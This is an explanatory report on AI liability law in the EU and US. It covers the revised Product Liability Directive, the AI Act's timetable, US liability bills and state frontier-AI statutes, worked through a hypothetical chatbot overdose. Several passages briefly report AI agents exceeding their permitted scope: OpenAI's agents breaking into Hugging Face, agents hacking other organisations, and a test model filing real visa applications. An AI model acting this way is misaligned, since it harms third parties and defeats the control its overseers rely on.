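The revised European Union directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The version that lawmakers adopted in 2024 set the date a day later, so neither law would have covered a product released on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

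A directive requires each member state to pass its own law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) has the latest available count, from late summer. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by then. Of the twelve countries with drafts, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven others had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

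Missing the deadline matters because one private party generally cannot sue another directly under a directive. If Spain has no new law by then, a patient in Madrid would have to sue a developer under the old Spanish rules. Judges would interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as the wording allowed.

### What an injured person has to prove

If the girl who received the wrong dose of fever medicine lives in a country that has passed the new law, the model inside the clinic's chatbot very probably counts as a component of the product. The directive's articles never mention general-purpose models, but they define a component as any item, tangible or not, that a manufacturer builds into its product or connects to it.

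The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective. The clinic, as maker of the chatbot, is liable for the same damage, and the family can claim the full amount from either the clinic or the developer. A contract between the two companies cannot reduce what the girl receives. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the chatbot's design, which would probably include the clinic's instructions to the model. The developer could not easily blame the father for failing to read the packet, because a third party's mistake does not reduce the victim's claim.

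The developer might argue instead that a wrong dose is information, not a product. The preamble to the European Union directive excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. But it expressly includes AI systems, and it states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The family has the stronger argument, but courts have not yet ruled on the question.

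To prove a defect, the family would want the developer's test results. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also make the developer compile scattered records into something a non-expert can follow. Belgium's government accepts that this goes beyond its existing law, according to Reed Smith. A developer that never tested children's doses would have no results to disclose, so the disclosure rule does not remove the incentive to avoid testing.

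The directive also contains several presumptions, which a judge must accept unless the defendant disproves them:

- The product was defective, if the defendant withholds evidence it should disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the damage, if the damage is typical of that defect.
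- Either or both of these, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

The girl's lawyers could argue that a dose several times the safe limit is an obvious malfunction, and liver damage is typical of an overdose. If that failed, they could use the third presumption without having to explain how the model works.

National laws may differ on how easily claimants can use that last presumption. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), who defend companies in such cases, object that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive". Jones Day reports that Sweden sees the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice. Countries may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows this, and it does not on this point, so the Court of Justice may have to decide.

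### Defects nobody could have found

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence resembles the one that New Jersey's highest court allowed in *Feldman*, but the relevant period can be much longer for software. The developer must consider what science could reveal for as long as the product stays within its control, which includes the time when it can still update the product.

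Suppose nobody could have detected a flaw in a hosted model in 2027, but in 2029 researchers publish a test that exposes it. The defence that the flaw was undetectable would probably fail for injuries that occur after the test was published, even if no victim had ever complained to the developer. Finland does not allow this defence at all, and other countries can exclude it for particular categories of product if they justify doing so.

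Manufacturers can normally also avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If an update made a safe model start recommending overdoses, the developer would be liable for the update. The preamble makes an exception where the developer supplies a fix and the owner does not install it. This would help developers of open-weight models, whose users decide whether to replace their copies.

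Some open models fall outside the directive because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A clinic that built such a model into its chatbot could still be liable for the model's defects, but the model's developer would not be. Whether a large company's free release counts as non-commercial is open to dispute, since the company may use it to attract paying customers.

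### Released in November, modified in February

The start date is hardest to apply when a model changes. Suppose a developer first offers a model in the EU in November 2026. In February 2027, the developer or another firm substantially modifies it. A clinic launches a chatbot built on the modified model in March, and the girl is hurt in June.

| Firm | What it released | Law that probably applies |
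|---|---|---|
| The clinic | The chatbot, March 2027 | New directive |
| The developer, if it modified the model | The modified model, February 2027 | New directive |
| The developer, if another firm modified the model outside its control | The original model, November 2026 | 1985 directive |
| The other firm, if it modified the model and supplied it to the clinic | The modified model, February 2027 | New directive |

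The clinic's liability is the clearest, because the chatbot is a new product. The clinic is also liable for a defective component, even one older than the new law. So whether the developer's component predates the law matters most to the girl if the clinic cannot pay for her care.

If the developer made the change itself, the argument for applying the new law depends mainly on the preamble, which treats a substantially modified product as a new one that became available when it was modified. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but does not bind them. The articles support the same reading by restarting the ten-year limit on claims after a substantial modification, but the article on the start date does not mention modifications.

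The change must also be substantial. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification counts only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. A developer could therefore argue that its November assessment had foreseen medical uses, so the February changes were not substantial. The preamble is looser and would count a change in the risk profile alone.

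If another firm made the change, the rules that apply to the developer depend on whether the change was within the developer's control, which includes modifications the developer authorised. A firm that trained the model further through the developer's own paid service probably had its consent. Consent is less clear if the firm downloaded the weights and altered them, though a licence that invites modification might be enough. If the change was outside the developer's control, the girl could sue the developer only under the 1985 rules, which lack the new presumptions and disclosure rights and left it unclear whether software was a product. The firm that made the change would escape liability if it proved that the defect lay in a part of the model it had not affected.

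It is also unclear when a hosted model reaches the market, even if nobody modifies it. For physical goods, EU law generally goes by when each unit reaches the market, so a car first sold in 2027 is a new product even if its design dates from 2024. A hosted model has no separate units, so a court could decide that the developer released it once, in November, or that it released it again when the clinic signed up in March. The first reading would keep clinics that join years later under the old rules, while the second would quickly bring most customers under the new directive.

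### A directive designed in two stages

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive is the closest the EU has come to staged liability in the full sense. The Commission proposed it in September 2022. The first stage would have made claims that depend on fault, such as negligence claims, easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. In the second stage, five years after the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law, the Commission would have reviewed whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed.

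The review would not have changed the law by itself. A developer in 2022 could foresee only that lawmakers would discuss strict liability, probably in the early 2030s, so it had little reason to prepare. The first stage never became law either.

Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that national governments had been very reluctant to proceed and that no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product liability law already cover some aspects of liability. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026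 changes to the AI Act, argued that the Act already provides a full rulebook. Kokalari also thinks that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules, and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors.

Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued in an interview a few days before the debate that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. In the debate, Soares reports, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger blows up at home, people call it junk and make the manufacturer pay.

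Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds for physical injuries, because the new Product Liability Directive treats software much as it treats a charger, but it is stronger for harms the directive doesn't cover. Neither discrimination, such as an AI hiring tool rejecting someone because of her race, nor purely financial loss is enough for a claim under the directive. Companies cannot claim under it at all, so if an AI agent damages a business's systems, the business has to rely on national law.

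Harm during testing may also fall outside the directive, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

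Kokalari's appeal to the AI Act does not answer Benifei's point about compensation. Síkela's account is harder to dismiss. If governments would not accept rules that made negligence easier to prove, they were even less likely to accept strict liability and compulsory insurance a few years later. A revived directive would face the same opposition unless the recent incidents have changed governments' minds.

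### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act took legal effect in August 2024, but its duties begin at different times. In July 2026, the EU adopted amendments that moved some of the start dates.

| Date | What begins | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses | Unchanged, but new bans on AI-made child abuse material and fake intimate images apply from 2 December 2026 |
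| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, with fines | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Postponed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed by a year |

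Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

For the first year, the Commission's AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. It also promised leniency to companies that signed a voluntary code of practice explaining how to comply. If a signatory did not fully implement the code straight after signing, the office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it to comply. The leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the office could start enforcing the rules in full. The promise made little difference until then, though it may have protected signatories from later penalties for shortcomings in that first year. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act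 guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports, so it had no such assurance.

Enforcement began as scheduled. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says the Commission sent developers requests for information about three weeks later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received them. The AI Office now also takes complaints about developers from firms that build on their general-purpose models, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). The clinic could complain if its supplier refused to provide documentation.

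The EU postponed duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules. The regulation's amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. As in Colorado, firms that had prepared on time had paid for work that their slower competitors could put off. The duties for general-purpose models may have kept their dates because they were already in force and applied to a few large companies that the Commission supervises directly.

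The amendments also confirm a generous exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. It lasts until a system's design changes significantly, and it covers new units of the same model. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but for other systems the exemption has no end date. Like the exemption that kept old American power plants running, it gives makers a reason to avoid improvements that would end it.

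### Two tests for a modified model

The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive also have different rules on who is responsible after a modification. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model usually becomes a provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The original developer may still have to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

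If training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the other firm would have to use more than 10²⁴ to cross the threshold. Training the model further on medical texts would normally take a tiny fraction of that. But a small amount of training can remove a model's safety features or make it recommend wrong doses, which could be a substantial modification under the Product Liability Directive. The firm could therefore be liable to the girl as a manufacturer without having a model provider's duties under the AI Act.

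Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg argue in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025) that a firm that becomes a provider under the AI Act should also become a manufacturer under the directive. Their test would consider both computing power and whether the change creates or increases risk. This would demand more than counting calculations, because a small firm would have to study the effects of its changes before it knew which rules applied. But computing power alone is a poor measure of whether a change could hurt a patient.

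The two laws also treat a developer's changes to its own model differently. Orrick reads the guidelines to mean that these changes never create a new model. A developer could therefore keep improving a model that it released in July 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. But a substantial change in 2027 would probably bring the same model under the Product Liability Directive's new rules immediately.

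### How a breach could help a victim

A breach of the AI Act could help the girl prove a defect, because the directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models fit this presumption poorly. A missing copyright policy is unrelated to an overdose, and the duties on large-scale risks concern dangers such as chemical weapons. Her lawyers could make a better argument if the developer failed to supply documentation that would have warned the clinic not to use the model for children's doses. The developer would reply that a duty to supply documents is not a product safety requirement.

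Even without the presumption, the Act could help claimants. It requires developers to keep records that a court can order them to disclose. A judge must also take into account any safety action by a regulator, though this does not by itself prove a defect. Signing the code of practice would not be a sufficient defense for a developer, because the code does not create a legal presumption that signatories comply.

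The duties for high-risk systems would be much more useful to victims, because they cover accuracy, robustness and the logging of what a system did. If the clinic's chatbot counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, those duties begin in August 2028. The girl, hurt in June 2027, could not rely on them, although she might be able to show that the chatbot broke existing rules for medical devices. The postponement therefore weakened victims' position even though liability law did not change. The exemption for older systems could make this effect last much longer than a year. If the clinic had bought the chatbot from a company that put it on the market before August 2028 and never significantly changed its design, a child hurt by it in 2031 could not use the presumption for these duties either.

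## What timetables have American lawmakers set or proposed?

No American law in force raises AI developers' liability in steps, and none of the main bills would. The proposals that run for a fixed period would limit what states may regulate. Most proposals to change what developers owe injured people would make the change all at once. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with staged dates, but these cover safety reports and audits, not compensation.

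| Proposal | Who gains or loses | Condition or standard | Timing | Existing tort claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Protects developers when professionals use their tools | Publish and update documentation | Acts from 1 December 2025; no end date | Removes those it covers | Introduced June 2025 |
| Ball's draft | Protects developers from new state duties in four areas | None | Three years from enactment | Keeps them | Private draft, 2025 |
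| Great American AI Act | Protects developers from state laws on model development | Federal safety duties apply instead | Three years | Probably keeps them | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Exposes developers and some deployers | Negligence, plus strict liability for defects | Suits filed after enactment, however old the conduct; no end date | Keeps them unless they conflict with it | Introduced September 2025 |
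| Blackburn's draft | Exposes developers and deployers | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Section 230 ends after two years | Probably keeps most | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Exposes developers and users of AI agents that hack | Recklessness | No stages announced | Adds to them | Announced September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Exposes developers | Liability despite reasonable care | No stages announced | Adds to them | Draft, October 2026 |
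| Future of Life Institute's model bills | Expose the largest developers | Strict liability for catastrophes; product liability | Five-year tail for open-weight models | Add to them | Templates, July 2026 |

Bills in the current Congress lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first, so almost all of these would have to start again.

### Immunity when a professional uses the model

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in the U.S. Senate (2025). It would make a developer immune from civil suits over its model's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. Before release, the developer must publish a technical description of the model, including its limitations, and a specification of its behaviour. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also warn professionals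 clearly about known failures. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

In the fever-medicine example, whether the family could sue the developer would depend on who typed the question. If a doctor at the clinic asked the model for a dose and gave it to the father, the developer would be immune, and the family could sue only the doctor and the clinic. If the father asked the chatbot himself, the family could probably still sue the developer, because no professional would have "used" the chatbot in the ordinary sense of the word.

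The RISE Act also requires a developer to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material type of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. For example, a developer might discover on 1 April that its model gives doctors the wrong doses for children, and do nothing. A child injured on 20 April would have a claim only if the developer was reckless, but a child injured on 20 May, after the deadline, would also have one if an updated warning would have stopped the doctor from relying on the model.

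This duty is weak because the developer can meet it by describing the failure without correcting it. A developer that knew of dangerous overdoses and only edited a document might still count as reckless, but the family would have to prove that. Because the 30 days start when the developer discovers the failure, the developer also has another reason not to look for failures.

The bill's immunity would cover conduct from 1 December 2025, which was still in the future when Lummis introduced it in June 2025. If Congress passed the same wording in June 2027, it would also remove claims over the previous 18 months of conduct. Only developers that had published the required documents before release would qualify, so Congress would be rewarding them for disclosures they had already chosen to make. The sponsor of a new version could avoid this by setting a later start date.

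### A three-year pause on new state duties

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes a three-year "learning period" in his draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025). During that period, no state could adopt or enforce new duties on developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure requirements and mental health. The bar would apply only to duties that regulate how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States could still regulate deployers and users.

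The draft would leave tort law in place by preserving state laws of general applicability. Its opening statement of principles describes tort law as better suited than fixed regulations to a fast-changing technology. Because mental health is on the list, a state could not pass a new statute requiring developers to test models for their effect on teenagers' mental health, but a parent like Megan Garcia could still sue for negligence.

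Ball's draft shares its name with the spaceflight learning period, which Congress has extended eight times, but it would impose duties on developers in the meantime. Within 180 days, a developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research over the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework. A developer with 25 million monthly users, some of whom might be children, would have to publish its model's intended behaviour. A firm that passed either threshold later would have 120 days to comply.

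The end of the three-year pause could still leave a gap. States could not adopt a covered law during the pause, even one that would take effect afterward. A legislature would have to start after the pause ended, and developers could use that time to argue for an extension.

Under the draft's section on existing lawsuits, courts should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control". That means both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. A developer that runs the clinic's model on its own servers might have such control, while one that published the weights probably would not. This gives open-weight developers an extra argument, though the section creates no presumption either way. The section would apply only to claims that arise after enactment.

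*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate proposal by Ball, would protect certified developers from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that volunteered, so the protection would depend on certification rather than a date. The protection should not affect the girl's family, because a father who asks a medical chatbot about medicine is not misusing it, but it could defeat a suit by the victim of a fraud that a customer committed with the model.

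### A liability bill that reaches backwards

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let an injured person bring a federal claim against a developer that designed its AI carelessly, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care".

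The drafting leaves some doubt about how strict that last ground is. In design cases, a claimant must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The clause requiring this refers to the carelessness ground but uses the language of the strict one, so developers would probably argue that it applies to both. The girl's family might meet the requirement anyway, for example by showing that the model could have asked for her weight before recommending a dose.

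The bill would usually remove the clinic from the federal case. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the court must dismiss a deployer if the developer is in court and solvent, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer takes its place and can try to recover the money later. A developer could not unreasonably limit liability through its contract with the clinic. An injured patient would in most cases have a claim against the developer under the AI LEAD Act, rather than against the doctor as under the RISE Act.

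The AI LEAD Act would cover harm from before its enactment, but claimants would have to sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. If the bill were enacted on 1 March 2027, an adult who learned in June 2023 that an AI system had injured them would have three months to sue, and one who learned in January 2023 would be too late.

Children would have much longer, because the four years do not start until they turn 18. The girl, aged four in 2028, could sue until about 2046. A developer would have to keep its test records for almost two decades to defend itself, and an insurer would have to set premiums for claims that might not be filed for that long.

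Under a rule based on the filing date, a model's release date makes no difference, so developers have no reason to rush one out before the law passes. But injured people have a reason to wait before suing. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco filed too early to benefit from the law. To do so, they would have to bring a new federal action, and a court might not let them litigate the same complaint twice.

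The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give victims more protection than its national minimum. A family that could not prove a defect under the federal act could still sue for negligence in state court.

### Bills about agents and catastrophes

Most of the newer liability proposals followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that if a firm makes an AI product recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency department, the people who made it should be responsible. His planned bill would make firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law is flexible enough to provide a basis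 for accountability, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

Hawley's partner on the bill is the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would create both civil and criminal liability for hacking, and says the senators have introduced it, whereas Roll Call reported that they planned to. Accounts of the bill's liability standard differ too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, writes that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That sounds closer to negligence, which is much easier to prove than recklessness. OpenAI could defend itself against a claim of recklessness over the Hugging Face break-in by showing that it had not recognised how serious the risk was, but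 to defend itself against a claim of negligence it would also have to show that a careful developer would not have recognised it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

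A victim of a rogue agent might gain more from Trahan's approach than from Hawley and Murphy's. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who helped design the Rhode Island bill, told reporters that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that under current law there might be nobody liable.

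The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a template for legislators that would impose strict liability only on frontier developers and only for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Universities, start-ups, deployers and users would be exempt. The institute also published a companion template on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The girl's family would need the companion template, because one child's liver damage is not catastrophic harm.

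The institute also proposes a five-year tail for open-weight models, during which the developer could still be held liable after giving up control. If the five years run from release, a developer that published a model in 2027 would stop facing these claims in 2032, although clinics might still be running copies in 2035. The limit would make the developer's risk easier to insure, but people harmed after the five years would have a claim only against the clinic.

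Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would take the opposite approach to catastrophes. It would protect frontier developers from liability when their models contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports, and would lose the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The institute's template singles out the largest disasters because victims may be unable to prove a defect, while SB 3444's approach makes more sense if the fear is that one judgment could bankrupt a developer. Because the protection would start at 100 deaths or serious injuries, a careless developer could owe full damages if 99 people were seriously injured but nothing if 100 were.

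### Repealing Section 230 in two years

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of the Trump America AI Act in March 2026. It would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would override some state AI regulations but let states adopt stronger protections. Its savings clause, which lists what the bill would not override, may also preserve much of the state law that applies to businesses in general. If so, people could still bring negligence suits over AI.

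Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for their users' posts, as PYMNTS reports. The repeal would take effect after two years, the clearest example in these federal proposals of a protection with a fixed end. But it would barely change developers' liability for what their own models write, because Section 230 probably does not cover most of that output now. Social media platforms would have the most to prepare for and the most reason to seek a postponement.

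### Would a federal pause block lawsuits?

Before the CLAIM Act, Trahan worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on the Great American AI Act. They released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 with four other House members. In their joint article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy can last only if both parties write it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft's proposed pause on state laws had already caused Trahan significant trouble.

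In return for the pause, large frontier developers would take on federal duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that each would have to hire at least one independent organisation to continually assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department, would license these organisations. Ball's certification scheme is similar but voluntary, and it would protect participating developers from some tort suits.

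Whether the pause would block lawsuits depends on what counts as a state law "targeting the development of AI models", the phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Negligence law applies to surgeons, drivers and software companies, so it does not target AI in any ordinary sense. The U.S. Supreme Court has also drawn fine distinctions between similar phrases. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat equipment that differed from the federal one. The Court held that this did not stop a man from suing an engine maker after a boat's propeller killed his wife, who had fallen overboard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal law barred states from adding a "requirement" for certain medical devices. The Court held that a damages award imposes a requirement, so the injured patient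 lost.

The Great American AI Act's wording looks closer to that of the statute in the boat case, so the girl's family could probably still sue for negligence. New liability statutes would be more likely to be preempted. A Rhode Island law that made AI developers strictly liable, or a state law based on the Future of Life Institute's templates, would apply to AI developers by name. The developer would argue that making it pay for its training choices regulates development, and the state would reply that the law concerns injuries. Congress could avoid years of litigation by adding a sentence that preserves claims for damages.

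If the pause worked as its wording suggests, it would create a rough first stage of liability. For three years, developers would face ordinary tort law but no new state statutes about model development. A second stage would not follow automatically, because states would regain the power to act but might not use it. Trahan's CLAIM Act could set a federal liability rule, but it is a separate draft, and Congress could pass the pause without it.

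ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported in June that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get through committee or the House, because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

### State laws with staged dates

Three states have gone further than Congress, though their laws regulate large frontier developers rather than compensate victims.

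| State | In force from | Main duties | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | State officials begin annual summaries of incidents in 2027 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

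New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require audits of developers' frameworks. The audits are delayed for a year, which gives developers time to write the frameworks.

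Injured people cannot sue under the California or New York law, which leave enforcement to the state. The Illinois law appears to work the same way. The statutes could still help victims indirectly. In its public framework, a developer states what it considers careful, so a plaintiff can point to any promise the developer broke. An Illinois audit would create a record that the developer did not write, and the developer could not avoid that record by choosing not to test.

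This help would mostly go to victims of disasters. California's law addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Courts usually treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence only when the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a missing report about cyberattack risks would not help a girl with liver damage. The reporting duty is also narrow. California officials took the view that it did not cover even the Hugging Face break-in.

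The Great American AI Act could also interrupt these timetables. If its pause began in March 2027 and covered all three laws, New York's law would have been in force for about two months, and the first Illinois audits would be delayed until at least 2030.

### The White House supports liability, then offers leniency

For much of autumn 2026, the Trump administration argued for relying on lawsuits rather than regulation. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI would be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. According to Eastland, President Trump went further and said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

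None of this gave victims a new legal claim. Bessent and Sacks were defending existing law, which courts have barely tested against developers. Their position is hard to reconcile with a federal liability shield such as the RISE Act, which would remove some of the liability they rely on.

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, when it was meant to fill in a practice form. In response, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify a penalty. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force used its first formal meeting to put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process,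 and the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

On 12 November, less than five weeks after its warning, the task force discussed a softer approach. It considered how to encourage critical infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. These providers, such as hospitals and power companies, are mostly potential victims rather than AI developers.

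Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, gives more detail but is a weaker source. It reports that the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The post is inconsistent about the date of the meeting, giving it as 14 November in one place and as Thursday, which was the 12th, in another. The 12-month figure may be right, but Reuters' description suggests the offer was at least partly for infrastructure companies, and it is unclear whether it covered developers at all.

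If agencies followed such advice, they would create a safe harbour with a planned end. Because it would rest on advice rather than a statute, an agency could ignore that advice or a later official could withdraw it. A developer deciding whether to report a serious failure would have to trust that the government would not change its policy again.

A federal law already gives companies some protection for sharing information about cyber threats, but it is also temporary. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, the law expires in December 2026. Congress originally set it to end in September 2025 and has since extended it.

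Leniency from federal agencies would not bind anyone else. California could continue its suit against OpenAI, and a hospital that lost its records to a rogue AI agent could still sue the developer for damages, even if the developer had reported the incident within the hour.

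## Who responds when an upstream supplier becomes liable?

When an upstream supplier becomes liable, its customers often change their behavior more than it does. After patients sued DuPont over another company's jaw implants, DuPont stopped selling material to makers of permanent implants. American firms then patented far fewer implants, while patenting of the material stayed about level. Customers also seem to respond when a supplier's liability shrinks. After Congress freed small-aircraft manufacturers from most suits over old planes, those planes had fewer accidents, apparently because their owners changed how they flew.

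The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act would leave liability with different firms in the AI supply chain. A legislature that phases in liability must also decide whether to start with developers, deployers or both.

### Why a developer may do too little

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to several competing deployers. They could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each deployer over its fee. Each deployer adds its own safety work, and they compete for customers. Only the deployers pay for accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. A deployer's cost per sale is

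a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the developer uses and *k* is the amount the deployer adds. The exponent *ρ* is less than one because general safety data suits a business less well than data it collects itself. The exponent *β* measures how quickly more data prevents accidents. Safety work can reduce the part of the cost that depends on *b*, but it can't reduce *a*.

The developer gains from making a model safer only because deployers will pay more for it, and that increase is only part of what deployers gain. Suppose ten clinics use a model, and $30 million of safety work by the developer would save each clinic $4 million, or $40 million in total. If the developer can bargain for only half of each saving, it would receive $20 million, so it doesn't do the work. The clinics would be better off covering the shortfall together, but each negotiates alone, after the developer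 has decided whether to do the work.

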